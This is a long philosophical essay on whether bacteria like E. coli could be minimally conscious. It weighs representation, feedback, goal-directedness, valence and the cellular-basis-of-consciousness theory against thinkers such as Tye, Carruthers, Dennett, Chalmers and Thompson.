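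The low-energy state resembles hunger in that it changes where the cell goes and ends when the cell is fed. But human bodies constantly monitor blood sugar, oxygen and internal temperature, and people feel very little of this. *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds* uses these examples to argue that representation in the sense of a flow of information is common, while conscious representation is presumably rarer. If most of our own internal monitoring is unfelt, finding some in a bacterium is only weak evidence that the bacterium feels anything.

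### Minimal cognition

Some researchers think bacteria have minds of a sort for reasons other than representation. In the 1980s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela argued that all living things are cognitive, because they maintain their own organisation and respond appropriately to their surroundings. Critics replied that this makes "cognition" little more than another word for life. As van Duijn and colleagues put it, we need to be able to tell the cognitive processes of a rabbit from those of a carrot. The philosopher Alvaro Moreno and colleagues held that cognition requires a nervous system, which carries fast signals separate from the slower chemistry of metabolism. They regarded bacterial swimming as just part of metabolism.

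Van Duijn and colleagues draw the line lower. They compare chemotaxis with the lac operon, a set of *E. coli* genes for digesting the sugar lactose that switches on when glucose is scarce and lactose is plentiful. The lac operon lets the cell adapt by changing its own chemical reactions, whereas chemotaxis moves the cell to a place with better conditions for its metabolism. They call chemotaxis sensorimotor coordination, meaning that sensing guides movement and movement changes what the cell senses next, and they propose it as the minimal form of cognition. Human thought would then be a far more elaborate form of sensorimotor coordination.

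Van Duijn and colleagues answer Moreno by saying that the chemotaxis pathway depends on metabolism for energy but is organised separately from it. Energy taxis makes this part of their argument less convincing, because the claim is less true when Aer guides the cell and false of Egbert's simulated bacterium. The comparison with the lac operon still works, because it depends on what the response changes and not on what drives it.

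None of this is about experience. Van Duijn and colleagues take no position on whether running and tumbling involve a genuine decision, because they are more interested in how cognition evolved. People adjust their grip on a cup without noticing, so coordinating sensing and movement isn't enough to show that a creature feels anything.

Šekrst's criteria for minimal cognition in fungi are broader. The system must use feedback to regulate its behaviour, keep its internal conditions within survivable limits, change its behaviour because of past interactions, and adapt over different time scales in ways that prepare it for the future. In one of Šekrst's examples, the wood-eating fungus *Phanerochaete velutina* grew from a block of wood across soil to a new piece of wood. Researchers then moved the original block to fresh soil without the new wood. When the fungus grew out again, it produced more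 threads on the side that had faced the food. In another study, researchers exposed 19 species of soil fungi to a mild heat shock at 35 °C and later a stronger one at 40 °C. Eight species grew better the second time than fungi without the earlier shock.

Šekrst mentions that the fungus may have regrown lopsidedly simply because the side that had faced the food carried more bits of fungus able to grow. As far as Šekrst knows, nobody has independently repeated the experiment either. But Šekrst doesn't think the simple explanation would show that the fungus lacks memory, because on this account memory is a lasting physical bias toward past resources. To have memory, the fungus needs no inner map or anything else that stands for the food. The bent branch still doesn't count, because its bend does nothing to keep the tree alive.

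*E. coli* comes close to meeting these standards. It has feedback, its energy sensors help keep it supplied, and methylation lets the recent past affect its behaviour. It is more doubtful that a memory of seconds or minutes prepares it for the future. But even meeting all four criteria, as Šekrst thinks fungi do, doesn't make an organism conscious. Šekrst lists conscious awareness among the things that more complex forms of cognition sometimes add.

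### Tye: content that can affect beliefs and desires

First-order representational theories explain experience by how a creature represents the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes the philosopher Michael Tye's theory as one of the two best known. Tye thinks a state is conscious if it has poised, abstract, nonconceptual, intentional content, or PANIC.

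"Intentional content" means what the state represents. It is abstract in that it concerns general features, such as redness, and not particular objects, since a hallucination needn't involve any object. It is nonconceptual because experience is more detailed than our concepts. People can tell apart two similar reds side by side without having a separate concept for each. It is poised, meaning ready to affect beliefs and desires. Seeing an apple can change what someone believes is in the house, and feeling hungry can make them want to eat.

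Tye uses the last condition to explain blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the visual part of the brain and say they can't see anything in part of their visual field. But when researchers make them guess what is there, they often guess correctly. Their brains are clearly taking in visual information, but Tye says it isn't poised to affect beliefs, because the patients don't believe their own guesses.

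The bacterium fails this condition. Even if its methylation level represents the recent concentration, that level affects how often the cell tumbles, and the cell doesn't seem to have any beliefs or desires for it to affect. Tye concludes that honey bees have experiences but plants, paramecia (single-celled swimmers) and caterpillars don't, partly because of how bees learn.

How much this counts against bacterial experience depends on how good Tye's theory is. Muehlhauser objects that Tye doesn't explain how a blindsight patient's guess differs from other weakly held impressions that presumably count as beliefs. *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds* points out that patients' guesses improve with practice, and that the word "river" or "money" shown in the blind area can affect how they understand the spoken word "bank". If such processing counts as belief, then content can affect beliefs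 without being conscious, and Tye's condition is too weak. If it doesn't, similar processing in insects probably doesn't either. The paper concludes that insects probably aren't conscious in either case, and suggests that bees are naturally blindsighted. In a later book on animals, Tye argues mainly from behaviour, and according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews his theory of consciousness plays no particular role there.

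### Carruthers: how simple a mind can be

Tye's condition is only as clear as the idea of a belief. In *On Being Simple Minded*, Carruthers gives an unusually definite account of what it takes to have beliefs and desires. An animal must have separate states for information and for goals, and these states must have internal structure and combine, according to their content, to select an action. It isn't enough that we can usefully describe the animal as if it had beliefs.

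Much insect behaviour doesn't meet this standard. The *Sphex* wasp drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it outside and goes in as if to check for intruders. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and goes in again, and it can repeat this many times. Flexible behaviour may not be enough either. Some male crickets sing to attract females while others wait silently nearby and intercept them, and a silent male may start singing if the singers disappear. Carruthers thinks a built-in program with conditional rules could produce this without beliefs or desires. Habits formed by conditioning don't meet the standard either.

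Honey bees are different, in Carruthers's view. A bee that has learned that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive can use this information to fly north when it wants nectar, and to fly south when it wants to return home from there. Bees can also get such information from other bees' dances, and they weigh the distance against the quality of the food before deciding whether to go. Carruthers finds it far more plausible that bees have one store of information serving several goals than that they have a separate program for each task, because separate programs would have to repeat much of the same calculation of distance and direction.

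Some psychologists, including Anthony Dickinson, think that an animal must also represent what its actions cause, as rats seem to do. Carruthers replies that knowing where things are is enough. Others might object that a bee can't freely recombine its ideas, for instance to think that one possible nest site is north of another. Carruthers replies that a bee has no use for such a thought, and that limited powers of inference don't show that it has no beliefs. He acknowledges that the evidence for mental maps in bees is disputed, though the argument needs only that they learn directions and distances.

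A bacterium has nothing like the bee's store of information. The cell uses its methylation level only to compare it with present binding, and the comparison affects only tumbling. The cell can't use the same record to seek the attractant for one purpose and avoid it for another. Energy sensing adds a second signal, but it acts on the same motors through the same proteins. Even *Azospirillum*, whose response to food depends on what other fuel it has, looks more like the cricket with its conditional program than like the bee. By Carruthers's standard, bacteria have no beliefs or desires, and if Tye is right about what experience requires, they have no experience.

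Carruthers rejects Tye's conclusion. He treats whether bees have beliefs and desires as a separate question from whether they are phenomenally conscious, and he thinks they aren't conscious. So in his view, giving a bacterium a more bee-like mind wouldn't make it conscious either.

Someone who believes that bacteria have experiences has to reject Tye's requirement, and there is some room to do so. In blindsight, information fails to reach a belief system that the person already has, so the condition doesn't show whether a creature that never had such a system could feel something. That leaves bacterial experience possible, but neither the methylation level nor the energy sensors give much reason to believe in it.

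## Acting on outcomes: feedback, goals and value

The remaining part of the proposed standard for minimal consciousness is acting to improve outcomes. A bacterium that sensed its surroundings and registered its energy supply, but did nothing about either, would soon die. The simplest way to improve outcomes is negative feedback, which many household machines also use.

### How feedback works

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 °C, its set point, when the room is at 17 °C. The thermostat responds to the 3-degree gap, which engineers call the error signal, by turning the boiler on. As the room warms, the error shrinks, and at 20 °C the boiler goes off. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the error returns and the boiler comes back on. The thermostat needs no information about the window to do this. The feedback is negative because the correction reduces the error that triggered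 it.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) used this idea to give "purpose" a meaning scientists could work with. They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed toward some final condition, and argued that all such behaviour needs negative feedback at some point. They counted a torpedo that homes in on its target as purposeful in its own right, but not a clock, which runs in an orderly way without heading for any final condition. An amoeba following a chemical also has feedback, but they saw no evidence that it predicts where a moving source is going, as a cat does when it runs toward where the mouse will be.

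The methylation system in *E. coli* is a good example of negative feedback. In its equation, the term (a₀ − a) is the error signal and the change in methylation is the correction. But this loop regulates the activity of an enzyme, not the cell's food supply. The swimming has no set point for food, since the cell keeps drifting up the gradient as long as its receptors can detect one. So the clearest set point in the system isn't the goal people mean when they say a bacterium is looking for food. The schematic swimmer is more like a thermostat, because its search for food switches on when its energy is below 5 and off when it isn't.

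### The thermostat objection

If pursuing a set point were enough for consciousness, thermostats would be conscious. Most people take this as a refutation of the idea.

The philosopher David Chalmers's *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* responds to Lloyd's proposal that a small artificial neural network could serve as a model of consciousness, and asks why we should stop there and not go down to the thermostat. Chalmers considers several ways to rule the thermostat out. Requiring a creature to report its experiences is too strict, because dogs and cats presumably have experiences. Requiring it to think about them also seems too strict, because people see the edges of their visual field without thinking about the experience. Requiring complexity doesn't help unless we can say what the complexity has to do. The essential feature of a case like colour vision seems to be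 that a process tells some conditions apart and makes the result available for controlling behaviour. A thermostat does that much, so Chalmers thinks it is just possible that there is something it is like to be one.

*Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* quotes Chalmers as writing that anyone who finds the idea of a conscious thermostat crazy should explain why. In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, Brette uses the same example against integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly a system's parts constrain one another. Brette objects that the theory implies virtually anything has some consciousness.

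The objection is therefore only as strong as our confidence that thermostats feel nothing. That confidence is reasonable, but it rests mostly on how unlike us thermostats are, and bacteria are very unlike us too. Anyone who thinks that bacteria are conscious and thermostats are not has to find a difference between them that is relevant to consciousness.

### Having something at stake

The most popular account of how organisms differ from thermostats is that an organism's goals are its own. A bacterium dies if it fails to get energy, but a thermostat isn't damaged if it fails to warm the room.

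Page (2026) argues in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* that a thermostat has nothing at stake, because its owner can change the set point without affecting its ability to work. The thermostat's conditions are set from outside, whereas an organism's are constitutive, meaning that it can go on operating only if it maintains them. The idea has roots in the work of Maturana and Varela, and in later enactivist writers, who trace value to an organism's constant and precarious effort to keep itself going.

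A cleaning robot that drives back to its charging station when its battery falls below 20 percent will stop working if it fails to get there. Its owner can't move this set point freely, because a robot set to return at 0 percent would run out of power before reaching the station. Page says that a machine has something at stake to the extent that it must actively maintain its own state to keep functioning, and that it must be able to fail. The robot seems to meet both conditions, at least in a small way.

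Being able to recharge the robot after its battery runs out doesn't seem enough to explain why a bacterium would have feelings and the robot wouldn't. Microbiologists keep *E. coli* in freezers for years and then revive it, so a cell can also stop and restart. An engineer could make the robot's failure final by storing its program in memory that is wiped when the power fails, and it would be odd if this change gave the robot feelings.

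An engineer chose the robot's 20 percent, and natural selection determined what *E. coli* swims toward. Neither the robot nor the individual cell made the choice itself, so the engineer's role doesn't do much to distinguish them.

A better reply is that a cell, unlike a robot, makes its own parts, including the receptors and enzymes that regulate it. Maturana and Varela's tradition requires this material self-production. Page instead holds that performing the right computations is enough, so suitable machines can also qualify. Only the stricter view clearly separates the robot from the bacterium.

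Neither explains why having something at stake should bring experience with it. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting wax and drawing in air, and it ceases to exist when it fails. It lacks the kind of feedback a thermostat has, since it doesn't do anything different when the wax runs low. A bacterium both maintains itself and uses feedback. Hardly anyone thinks that a flame or a thermostat feels anything, so a defender of the argument about stakes has to say that feeling appears when the two features are combined. That may be true, but the argument doesn't show it. The argument is much better at explaining whose goal a system is pursuing.

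### Are the goals really there?

Even that question applies only if the system has a goal, and some philosophers think whether it has one depends on how well we can predict what it does by attributing goals to it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a method of prediction called the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works very well for people, fairly well for clams, and a little for thermostats. A clam, for example, stays shut while it "believes" there is danger nearby.

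For Dennett, to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity. We choose whether to take the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. A lectern doesn't qualify as a believer, because saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there only predicts that it will stay put, which we already knew.

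Dennett also explains why a thermostat is such a poor example of a system with beliefs. The same device could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about heat. If we gave it several ways of measuring how cold the room is, and had it choose and buy the fuel, it could do fewer and fewer other jobs, and it would make more sense to say that it had beliefs about heat.

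*E. coli* is close to the thermostat on this range. The same CheA and CheY proteins steer the cell in response to whatever binds to its receptors, and to its energy level. The biochemistry also predicts its behavior better than "it wants food" does. If we relied on that description, we would expect Adler's mutants, which couldn't use galactose, not to be attracted to it, but they were.

Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds another test. We are justified in saying an animal has goals when it gets food in many different ways, in response to different signs, and no single mechanism accounts for exactly those behaviours. A single mechanism accounts for everything a thermostat does. *E. coli* comes only slightly closer to passing the test, since most of what we call its food-seeking runs through one pathway to the motors.

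Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, rejects this approach because it concerns what is useful to an observer, not what matters to the system. The argument rests on a simulation of "animats", artificial creatures that moved left or right to catch falling blocks of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. Each had two sensors, two motors and up to four elements in between, which started out unconnected. Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, and animats that did better were more likely to be copied, with random mutations. Thirteen populations reached a perfect score.

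Six of the 13 animats had looped connections, so their inner elements affected one another. Others were feedforward, with signals running only from sensors to motors. Albantakis compares one animat of each type. The two were equally successful, and an observer would say that both were trying to catch small blocks. But according to integrated information theory, only the looped one contained a unified entity. The theory's measure, Φ, is roughly the information lost when we cut a system into parts at its weakest point, and it is always zero for a feedforward system. Albantakis concludes that the feedforward animat is a cascade of switches with no point of view from which anything could be a goal, and that we can't infer agency from behaviour that looks goal-directed.

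By this standard the bacterium does better than the schematic swimmer. The swimmer's stored reading is only a delayed copy of its sensor, and nothing downstream affects it. In the bacterium, CheA's activity and methylation affect each other, forming the kind of loop that Φ is sensitive to. But Albantakis doesn't attribute goals even to the animat with a loop, and thinks a system needs an enormous number of mechanisms to have goals of its own. That animat has only two inner elements, so it could make at most three distinctions, on the order of "this way, not that way".

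The central question is whether two systems that always behave alike could differ in whether they have goals. Dennett's account seems to imply that they could not, at least where the behaviour is all we have to predict, while Albantakis's requires that they could. No behavioural experiment could settle this, and Albantakis's account depends on a disputed theory. Even if we look inside the system, I think we still have to interpret what we find.

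Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that tests of behaviour depend on the researcher's starting definitions of "goal" and "agent", while tests of internal states depend on a view about what those states mean. Both kinds of test also assume that we can list the possible goals. For *E. coli* the list might include aspartate, food, energy or more descendants, and much of its swimming fits all four.

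A third position is that bacteria are agents but not cognitive agents. Fulda (2013), in *Bacteria Cognition and Natural Agency*, thinks we wrongly assume that pursuing a goal requires representing it, which forces us to say either that bacteria are mere machines or that they have beliefs and desires. Fulda instead treats agency as a capacity, varying in degree, to respond reliably to surroundings as opportunities for reaching one's goals. All natural agents have biological goals, but cognitive agents can also act on goals that aren't biological, as a person on hunger strike does and a bacterium can't. *Natural Agency* (2017) makes the same case, calling single-celled organisms too adaptive to be mere machines.

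Van Duijn and colleagues disagree, calling chemotaxis a minimal form of cognition, though the dispute seems largely about the word "cognition". On either view, the bacterium could pursue its goals without feeling anything.

### Three ways of acting on outcomes

Goals can guide behaviour in three increasingly demanding ways. The first is a fixed response that tends to help and that the individual's own results never change. The second is a response that the individual's results adjust. A rat presses a lever more often if pressing brings food, but this doesn't require the rat to expect food when it presses. The third is an action that the animal chooses because of how much it currently values the expected result. Psychologists often reserve "goal-directed" for this third kind, but bacteria pursue goals in a broader sense, so "value-guided" is clearer.

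A hungry rat may press a lever out of habit or because it wants the food. Researchers can tell which with an outcome-devaluation experiment, in which they change the value of the food without letting the rat learn anything new about the lever. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson reported the first such result with illness. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then, in several sessions, made some of them ill with lithium chloride after they had eaten the pellets. The other rats also had pellets and illness, but not together. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets then pressed less than the others.

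The test works because researchers deliver no pellets during it. Every pellet the rat got by pressing was good, so a mere habit should be as strong as before. If the rat presses less, it must have combined two things it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

Illness might simply make rats less active, so newer experiments give each rat two actions and two foods. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), the foods were pellets and a vanilla-flavoured sugar solution. Over five two-day cycles, each rat received lithium chloride after one food and harmless salt water after the other. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* (2016) reduced the value of one food by letting rats eat their fill of it. For the first five minutes of the test, neither lever delivered anything, and the rats pressed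 less on the lever that used to bring the food they had tired of. All three groups did this, whatever drug treatment they had received.

Rats don't always act this way. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats learned which of two levers to press to earn pellets in response to each of two signals, and some of them then learned to avoid the pellets. When tested without pellets, these rats still chose the correct lever and pressed it about as often as the others did. They pressed less only when the pellets came back. The results of past presses had shaped their behavior, but the current value of the pellets wasn't guiding it.

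The bacterium is at the least demanding level. It corrects itself as it swims, since a run lasts longer when concentrations are rising, but this affects only the current run. Once methylation has settled, the cell responds to the next rise as it would have before, however many runs have ended badly. The schematic swimmer is at the same level, because it would keep swimming toward its food whenever its energy was low, even if the food had become poisonous.

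A change in behaviour with need is not enough to show value-guided action. *Azospirillum* stops pursuing food when it has another fuel, and in one way it adjusts more readily than a rat. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their lever pressing when no pellets came, unless they had already eaten the pellets while not hungry. The rats apparently had to learn what the food was worth to them in that state. The bacterium responds straight away because its energy level directly controls its swimming, which doesn't require it to know what food is worth or to expect food at all.

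### Functional valence and felt valence

Two works from 2026 make valence central, for different reasons. Page lists it as one of six basic computations that every adaptive system must perform. Valence here means weighting inputs and internal states toward approach or avoidance. Page argues that without such weights, a creature's behaviour would have no connection to what helps or harms it. Page finds them everywhere, from the receptors of single cells to the mushroom bodies of insect brains and the amygdala in vertebrates.

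If Page is right, valence in this functional sense can't do much to help us tell which organisms are conscious. Finding it in a bacterium would show that the bacterium is adaptive, which we already knew. Finding it in every organism wouldn't favor the view that all life is sentient over the view that only some organisms are conscious, since both views predict it if no organism can survive without these weights.

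*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model, built mainly to assess AI systems, that combines 13 "stances" on what indicates consciousness. On the "simple valence" stance, a system that responds flexibly to good and bad things has a basic form of consciousness, even without complex thought or self-reflection. Evidence includes consistent preferences and behaviour that expresses liking or disliking. The stance knowingly sets aside the gaming problem, which is that a designer can make a system look as if it has feelings when it doesn't. That problem matters for chatbots but doesn't apply to bacteria, because nobody designed them to imitate us.

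"Evaluative cognition" is the feature that counts most under this stance. The model's base settings imply that about 11 percent of non-conscious systems have it, compared with 75 percent of conscious ones. The model initially gives any system a one-in-six chance of being conscious. If we were certain that a system had evaluative cognition, and considered nothing else, this would rise to about 57 percent.

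But whether a bacterium has evaluative cognition depends on what "subjective" means in Shiller and colleagues' definition, a capacity for judgments that "go beyond mere classification to include subjective appraisals". If it means felt, we would have to know whether the bacterium has feelings before we could apply the test. If it means only consistent approach and avoidance, the bacterium passes easily, but so does the schematic swimmer, and 11 percent looks far too low unless most microbes are conscious. Either way, the number isn't independent evidence about bacteria. The stance also gives strong weight to learning, which *E. coli*'s chemotaxis doesn't clearly involve.

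In people, at least, functional valence can occur without felt valence. Someone who touches a hot pan pulls their hand away before feeling pain, because the spinal cord can trigger the movement before the signal reaches the brain. This avoidance doesn't seem to depend on feeling. A defender of bacterial experience could suggest that the spinal cord has a faint feeling of its own that the person can't report. We can't rule that out, but it is much more speculative than the claim it is meant to support.

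We have more reason to suspect feeling in the rat than in the bacterium. The rat seems to learn what a food is worth by eating it, presumably from how good the food tastes at the time. We could also describe the change as an update to a stored value, without mentioning taste. But the rat is a mammal with a brain much like ours, and people in its position taste the food. The bacterium lacks both that resemblance to us and a stored value that its experience could change.

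Some philosophers define valence as something felt. On that definition, we can't call the bacterium's approach and avoidance weights valence until we have shown that the cell feels something, so we can't use them as evidence that it does.

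## The claim that these three abilities are enough

*E. coli* senses chemicals in the water, registers its own energy supply and swims in a way that tends to keep it fed. If those three abilities are enough for minimal consciousness, there is something it is like to be a gut bacterium. Several theories lead to this conclusion. In some, the bacterium is conscious because it is alive, which excludes the schematic swimmer. In others, consciousness depends only on how a system works, so the swimmer may be conscious too.

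### The Cellular Basis of Consciousness

Reber first proposed the CBC theory in the 1990s. In a 2016 article, he held that any creature with flexible cell walls, sensitivity to its surroundings and the ability to move is sentient, which is close to saying that sensing and acting are enough. In *The CBC theory and its entailments*, Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023) count plants as conscious, so a creature no longer has to move around, though it does have to be alive. They also claim that every cell is aware of itself and has experiences that feel good or bad.

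Their main argument runs roughly like this:

1. Bacteria and other simple cells learn, remember, make decisions, anticipate events and cooperate, sometimes at a cost to themselves.
2. Genes without sentience couldn't have produced all this, because each ability would have had to evolve separately.
3. So the first cells were sentient.
4. Every later organism descends from those cells, and evolution rarely throws away a trait that works.
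5. So all living things are sentient.

Reber and colleagues call the alternative in the second step "simply inconceivable". But they also say that their theory starts by assuming that life and sentience go together, and they deliberately treat "sentience", "cognition" and "consciousness" as loose synonyms. Much of the argument depends on that choice. A bacterium retains information about the recent past, which is good evidence of cognition in Lyon's broad sense. It is evidence of experience only if we already assume that cognition comes with experience.

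The second step also has a biological problem, because different abilities can share the same machinery. *E. coli* uses one set of proteins to respond to many chemicals and to its own energy supply, so a separate system didn't have to evolve for each.

Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, describes another version of the argument, from Reber and the plant biologist František Baluška. They hold that cells without sentience would behave rigidly, by reflex, and so couldn't have survived in a changing world. *Debunking a myth* (2020), a critique of the idea that plants are conscious, replies that cells can adjust their physiology in complex ways without consciousness. Methylation is a good example, since three equations account for how it adjusts the cell's response. The critique also says that single cells can learn only in simple ways, such as habituation, whereas Reber and colleagues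 credit bacteria with associative learning.

Reber and colleagues say that consciousness needs a boundary, a system that takes in and assesses information for the whole cell, and a memory that the cell can retrieve and use. They say that only living cells have all three. But the cleaning robot that returns to its charger has a casing, a processor that combines its sensor readings, and a memory. To exclude the robot, they would have to require a cell membrane and explain why a membrane matters for consciousness.

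Defenders of the claim have looked inside the cell for structures that might support consciousness, as in *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains* (Baluška, Miller and Reber, 2021). According to Thompson, the candidates have included electrically excitable membranes, the protein fibres of the cell's internal skeleton, and certain proteins with fivefold symmetry. These structures help cells detect things, but Thompson objects that they are plausible sources of feeling only if we already assume that detecting is feeling.

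The argument from anaesthetics is more testable. Drugs that make people unconscious also make plants and some single-celled organisms, such as paramecia, stop responding to stimuli. Reber and colleagues ask why an organism that feels no pain would be sensitive to compounds that block pain. But a chemical can disrupt a process that never evolved to detect it. Cyanide, for example, stops respiration in people and many bacteria, and neither needs to sense it. Thompson thinks the argument would work if anaesthetics also stopped bacteria from responding to stimuli and if researchers could show that the drugs always act specifically on sentience. Thompson also cites the counterargument that anaesthetics affect cells in many different ways, so sensitivity to them isn't definitive evidence of sentience.

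### Cells that behave like animals

Some cells seem to behave much like animals. Reducing Suffering reproduces Bray's account of an amoeba that the naturalist Herbert Jennings watched trying to engulf a smooth, round cyst of another single-celled organism. The cyst kept rolling away, and the amoeba followed it along a circular path for fifteen minutes, trying again and again, until it lost the cyst. Jennings thought the amoeba sought food in much the same way as far more complex animals do.

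It is hard to picture this without thinking that the amoeba wanted the cyst. Reber, Baluska and Miller (2022), in *All living organisms are sentient*, make the likeness part of their case and describe feelings as "states of preference". If that is all a feeling is, the amoeba has feelings, and so does anything else that consistently approaches some things and avoids others. Varela was more careful in a 1987 conversation with the Dalai Lama, which Thompson quotes. He said that an amoeba is sentient in the sense that it distinguishes what it likes from what it doesn't, but denied that it is conscious of pain or pleasure.

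Resemblance to us is much better evidence of consciousness in a dog than in an amoeba. A dog resembles us in its behaviour, brain and evolutionary history, and the three support one another. An amoeba resembles us only in its behaviour, and even an oil droplet can look as if it is chasing something. Apparent choice in bacteria can also have an ordinary explanation. *The need for a new perspective on decision-making in bacteria* (2025) reports the critics' point that individual cells behave differently partly because, by chance, they contain different amounts of certain proteins.

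Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, conclude that the arguments for CBC either lack evidence or conflict with established facts. They cite converging evidence from humans and animals that particular parts of the brain contribute crucially to consciousness. This evidence is a good reason to doubt that bacteria have experiences like ours, but because it all comes from creatures with brains, it can't easily show that nothing simpler has any experience.

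### Does a complete explanation leave room for feeling?

In *Bacteria and the cellular basis of consciousness* (Woodruff, 2016), the neuroscientist Michael Woodruff uses the genetics of chemotaxis to argue against the theory. He starts from the premise that if sentience is real and has effects, it must do something in any bacteria that have it. Reber also thinks sentience reduces to biological mechanisms, so it ought to show up in the mechanism of chemotaxis. But biologists know which genes make the receptors, CheA, CheY and the motor's switch, and roughly thirty genes that build the motor itself. These genes seem to explain the swimming completely, so Woodruff concludes that we have no reason to add sentience to the explanation.

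This reasoning would apply equally well to a rat. Suppose neuroscientists could one day trace every signal from a rat's tongue to the paw that presses the lever. They could then explain the lever pressing completely without needing to mention that the pellets tasted good. If a complete mechanistic explanation is a reason to deny sentience, we would have to deny it in rats as soon as we understood them well enough, and then in people.

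Woodruff could reply that we would find sentience among the rat's mechanisms, perhaps as some pattern of brain activity that goes with reported feelings in humans. But Reber can say the same about the bacterium, and suggest that its sentience is the activity of its receptors and enzymes. A physicist can explain the pressure of a gas by the motion of its molecules without mentioning temperature, and this doesn't show that the gas has no temperature. Reber hasn't given much reason to believe that sentience is the same as receptor activity, but Woodruff's argument doesn't show that it isn't.

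Thompson notices the same difficulty, asks for an argument that we cannot explain the behaviour of single cells without sentience, and finds that nobody has one. But Thompson admits being able to take the same sceptical view of animals. Philosophers who think they can conceive of zombies, beings physically like us but without experience, say they can take it of people too.

So the argument is best understood as being about evidence. If the chemistry makes the cell climb the gradient whether or not it feels anything, the climbing shouldn't change our minds about whether it does. A complete account of the rat would weaken the evidence from lever pressing in the same way, but we would still have the evidence from the rat's likeness to us, which we don't have for the bacterium.

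Woodruff's other argument is about inheritance. If we inherited sentience from bacteria, genes for it should run through the whole history of life, much as Hox genes control body layout in animals as different as fruit flies and people. Woodruff finds that the chemotaxis genes don't have this continuity. This is a fair challenge to a theory that appeals to evolution, but chemotaxis genes may be the wrong place to look. Fields and colleagues, whose physicalist theory also extends consciousness to single cells, say that many of the mechanisms cells use for memory and communication are ancient and widespread. A defender of CBC could locate sentience in those mechanisms, though shared mechanisms wouldn't establish that sentience is shared too.

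### Did experience have to start with the first cell?

Reber and colleagues argue that something close to a miracle must have happened if the usual view is right. If birds were the first creatures with experience, for example, then some animal with feelings must have had parents that were "dumb as rocks". They call this the emergentist's dilemma. They also complain that nobody has said how neurons create consciousness when other cells can't. Placing sentience in the first cell would avoid both problems.

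Critics replied that evolution often produces new features. Mallatt and Feinberg (2017), in *Consciousness is not inherent in but emergent from life*, say that living organisms have many such emergent features. They think consciousness is one of them, and that it arose in the first vertebrates and arthropods as their nervous systems became more elaborate. The neuroscientist Key, in *Cellular basis of consciousness*, says that Reber's theory rests on supposition, false premises and a misunderstanding of evolution, and that it has little power to explain or predict anything about experience.

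Reber and colleagues grant that evolution produces dramatic gains in function, such as flight, but say that these all had precursors in ancient microbes. Perhaps they did, but the precursors of flight couldn't fly, and the precursor of feeling could likewise have been sensing without feeling. Common descent would explain why we inherited sentience if the first cells had it, but it doesn't show that they had it. Broude (2016), in *Still wondering how flesh can feel*, makes the related complaint that Reber asserts the continuity of mind across evolution without defending it.

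In response to the first commentaries, Reber wrote that all except Key's found some virtue in the theory's core assumption. Woodruff, however, had rejected the theory outright. Reber claimed that CBC has the advantages of turning the search for the biochemical basis of sentience away from the human brain and shrinking the "emergentist miracle" to a far simpler scale. In a later response, Reber conceded that Mallatt and Feinberg were right about the lack of supporting data and offered a partial remedy, but thought they had misunderstood the theory's view of evolution.

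I think the second advantage is smaller than it looks. Velmans, a psychologist, points out that Reber's theory also has a discontinuity, at the point where the first sentient creatures appeared. Velmans suggests that the way to avoid a miracle is to treat consciousness as basic, as physicists treat matter and energy. Reber and colleagues now acknowledge that they have their own version of the dilemma, and hope that research on the origin of life will help. But even if that research showed how a membrane, a metabolism and a set of genes came together, we would still have to ask why the result felt like anything. Ball, a philosopher, objects that we could grant that amoebae are conscious and still not know why they feel the way they do, though Ball does think studying simple minds might be a good way to look for a theory.

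CBC's one real attraction is that it treats the origins of life and experience as a single great transition, while other views need two. That makes it simpler, but simplicity is a weak reason to believe it, especially since we don't know whether experience needed a sudden transition.

### Life as self-production

Thompson examines an argument from the enactivists, who define a living thing as one that produces itself. A bacterium's chemistry makes its membrane, and the membrane holds the chemistry together. The bacterium also regulates itself to stay within the conditions it can survive. Thompson asks whether being alive guarantees sentience, meaning the capacity for feelings that are pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral.

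The argument begins with the idea that a system responds to events as good or bad for it if it has to keep itself going in precarious conditions and adjusts itself accordingly. Enactivists call this sense-making. Every living thing is such a system, and bacteria are the simplest known example. Sense-making implies motivation and affect, meaning that the system is drawn toward some things and repelled by others, and has positive and negative feelings to match. On this argument, every living thing therefore has feelings.

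Thompson thinks the step from sense-making to affect is the weak one. Aspartate attracts *E. coli* in the sense that the cells collect where there is more of it, whereas a person who feels attracted to something is in a state that feels a certain way. The argument works only if the first kind of attraction implies the second, but Thompson finds no logical connection between them and no need to assume feelings to explain the bacteria's behaviour. Another problem is that an immune system and an ant colony may also count as self-maintaining systems that make sense of their surroundings, and we don't usually think of either as an individual with feelings.

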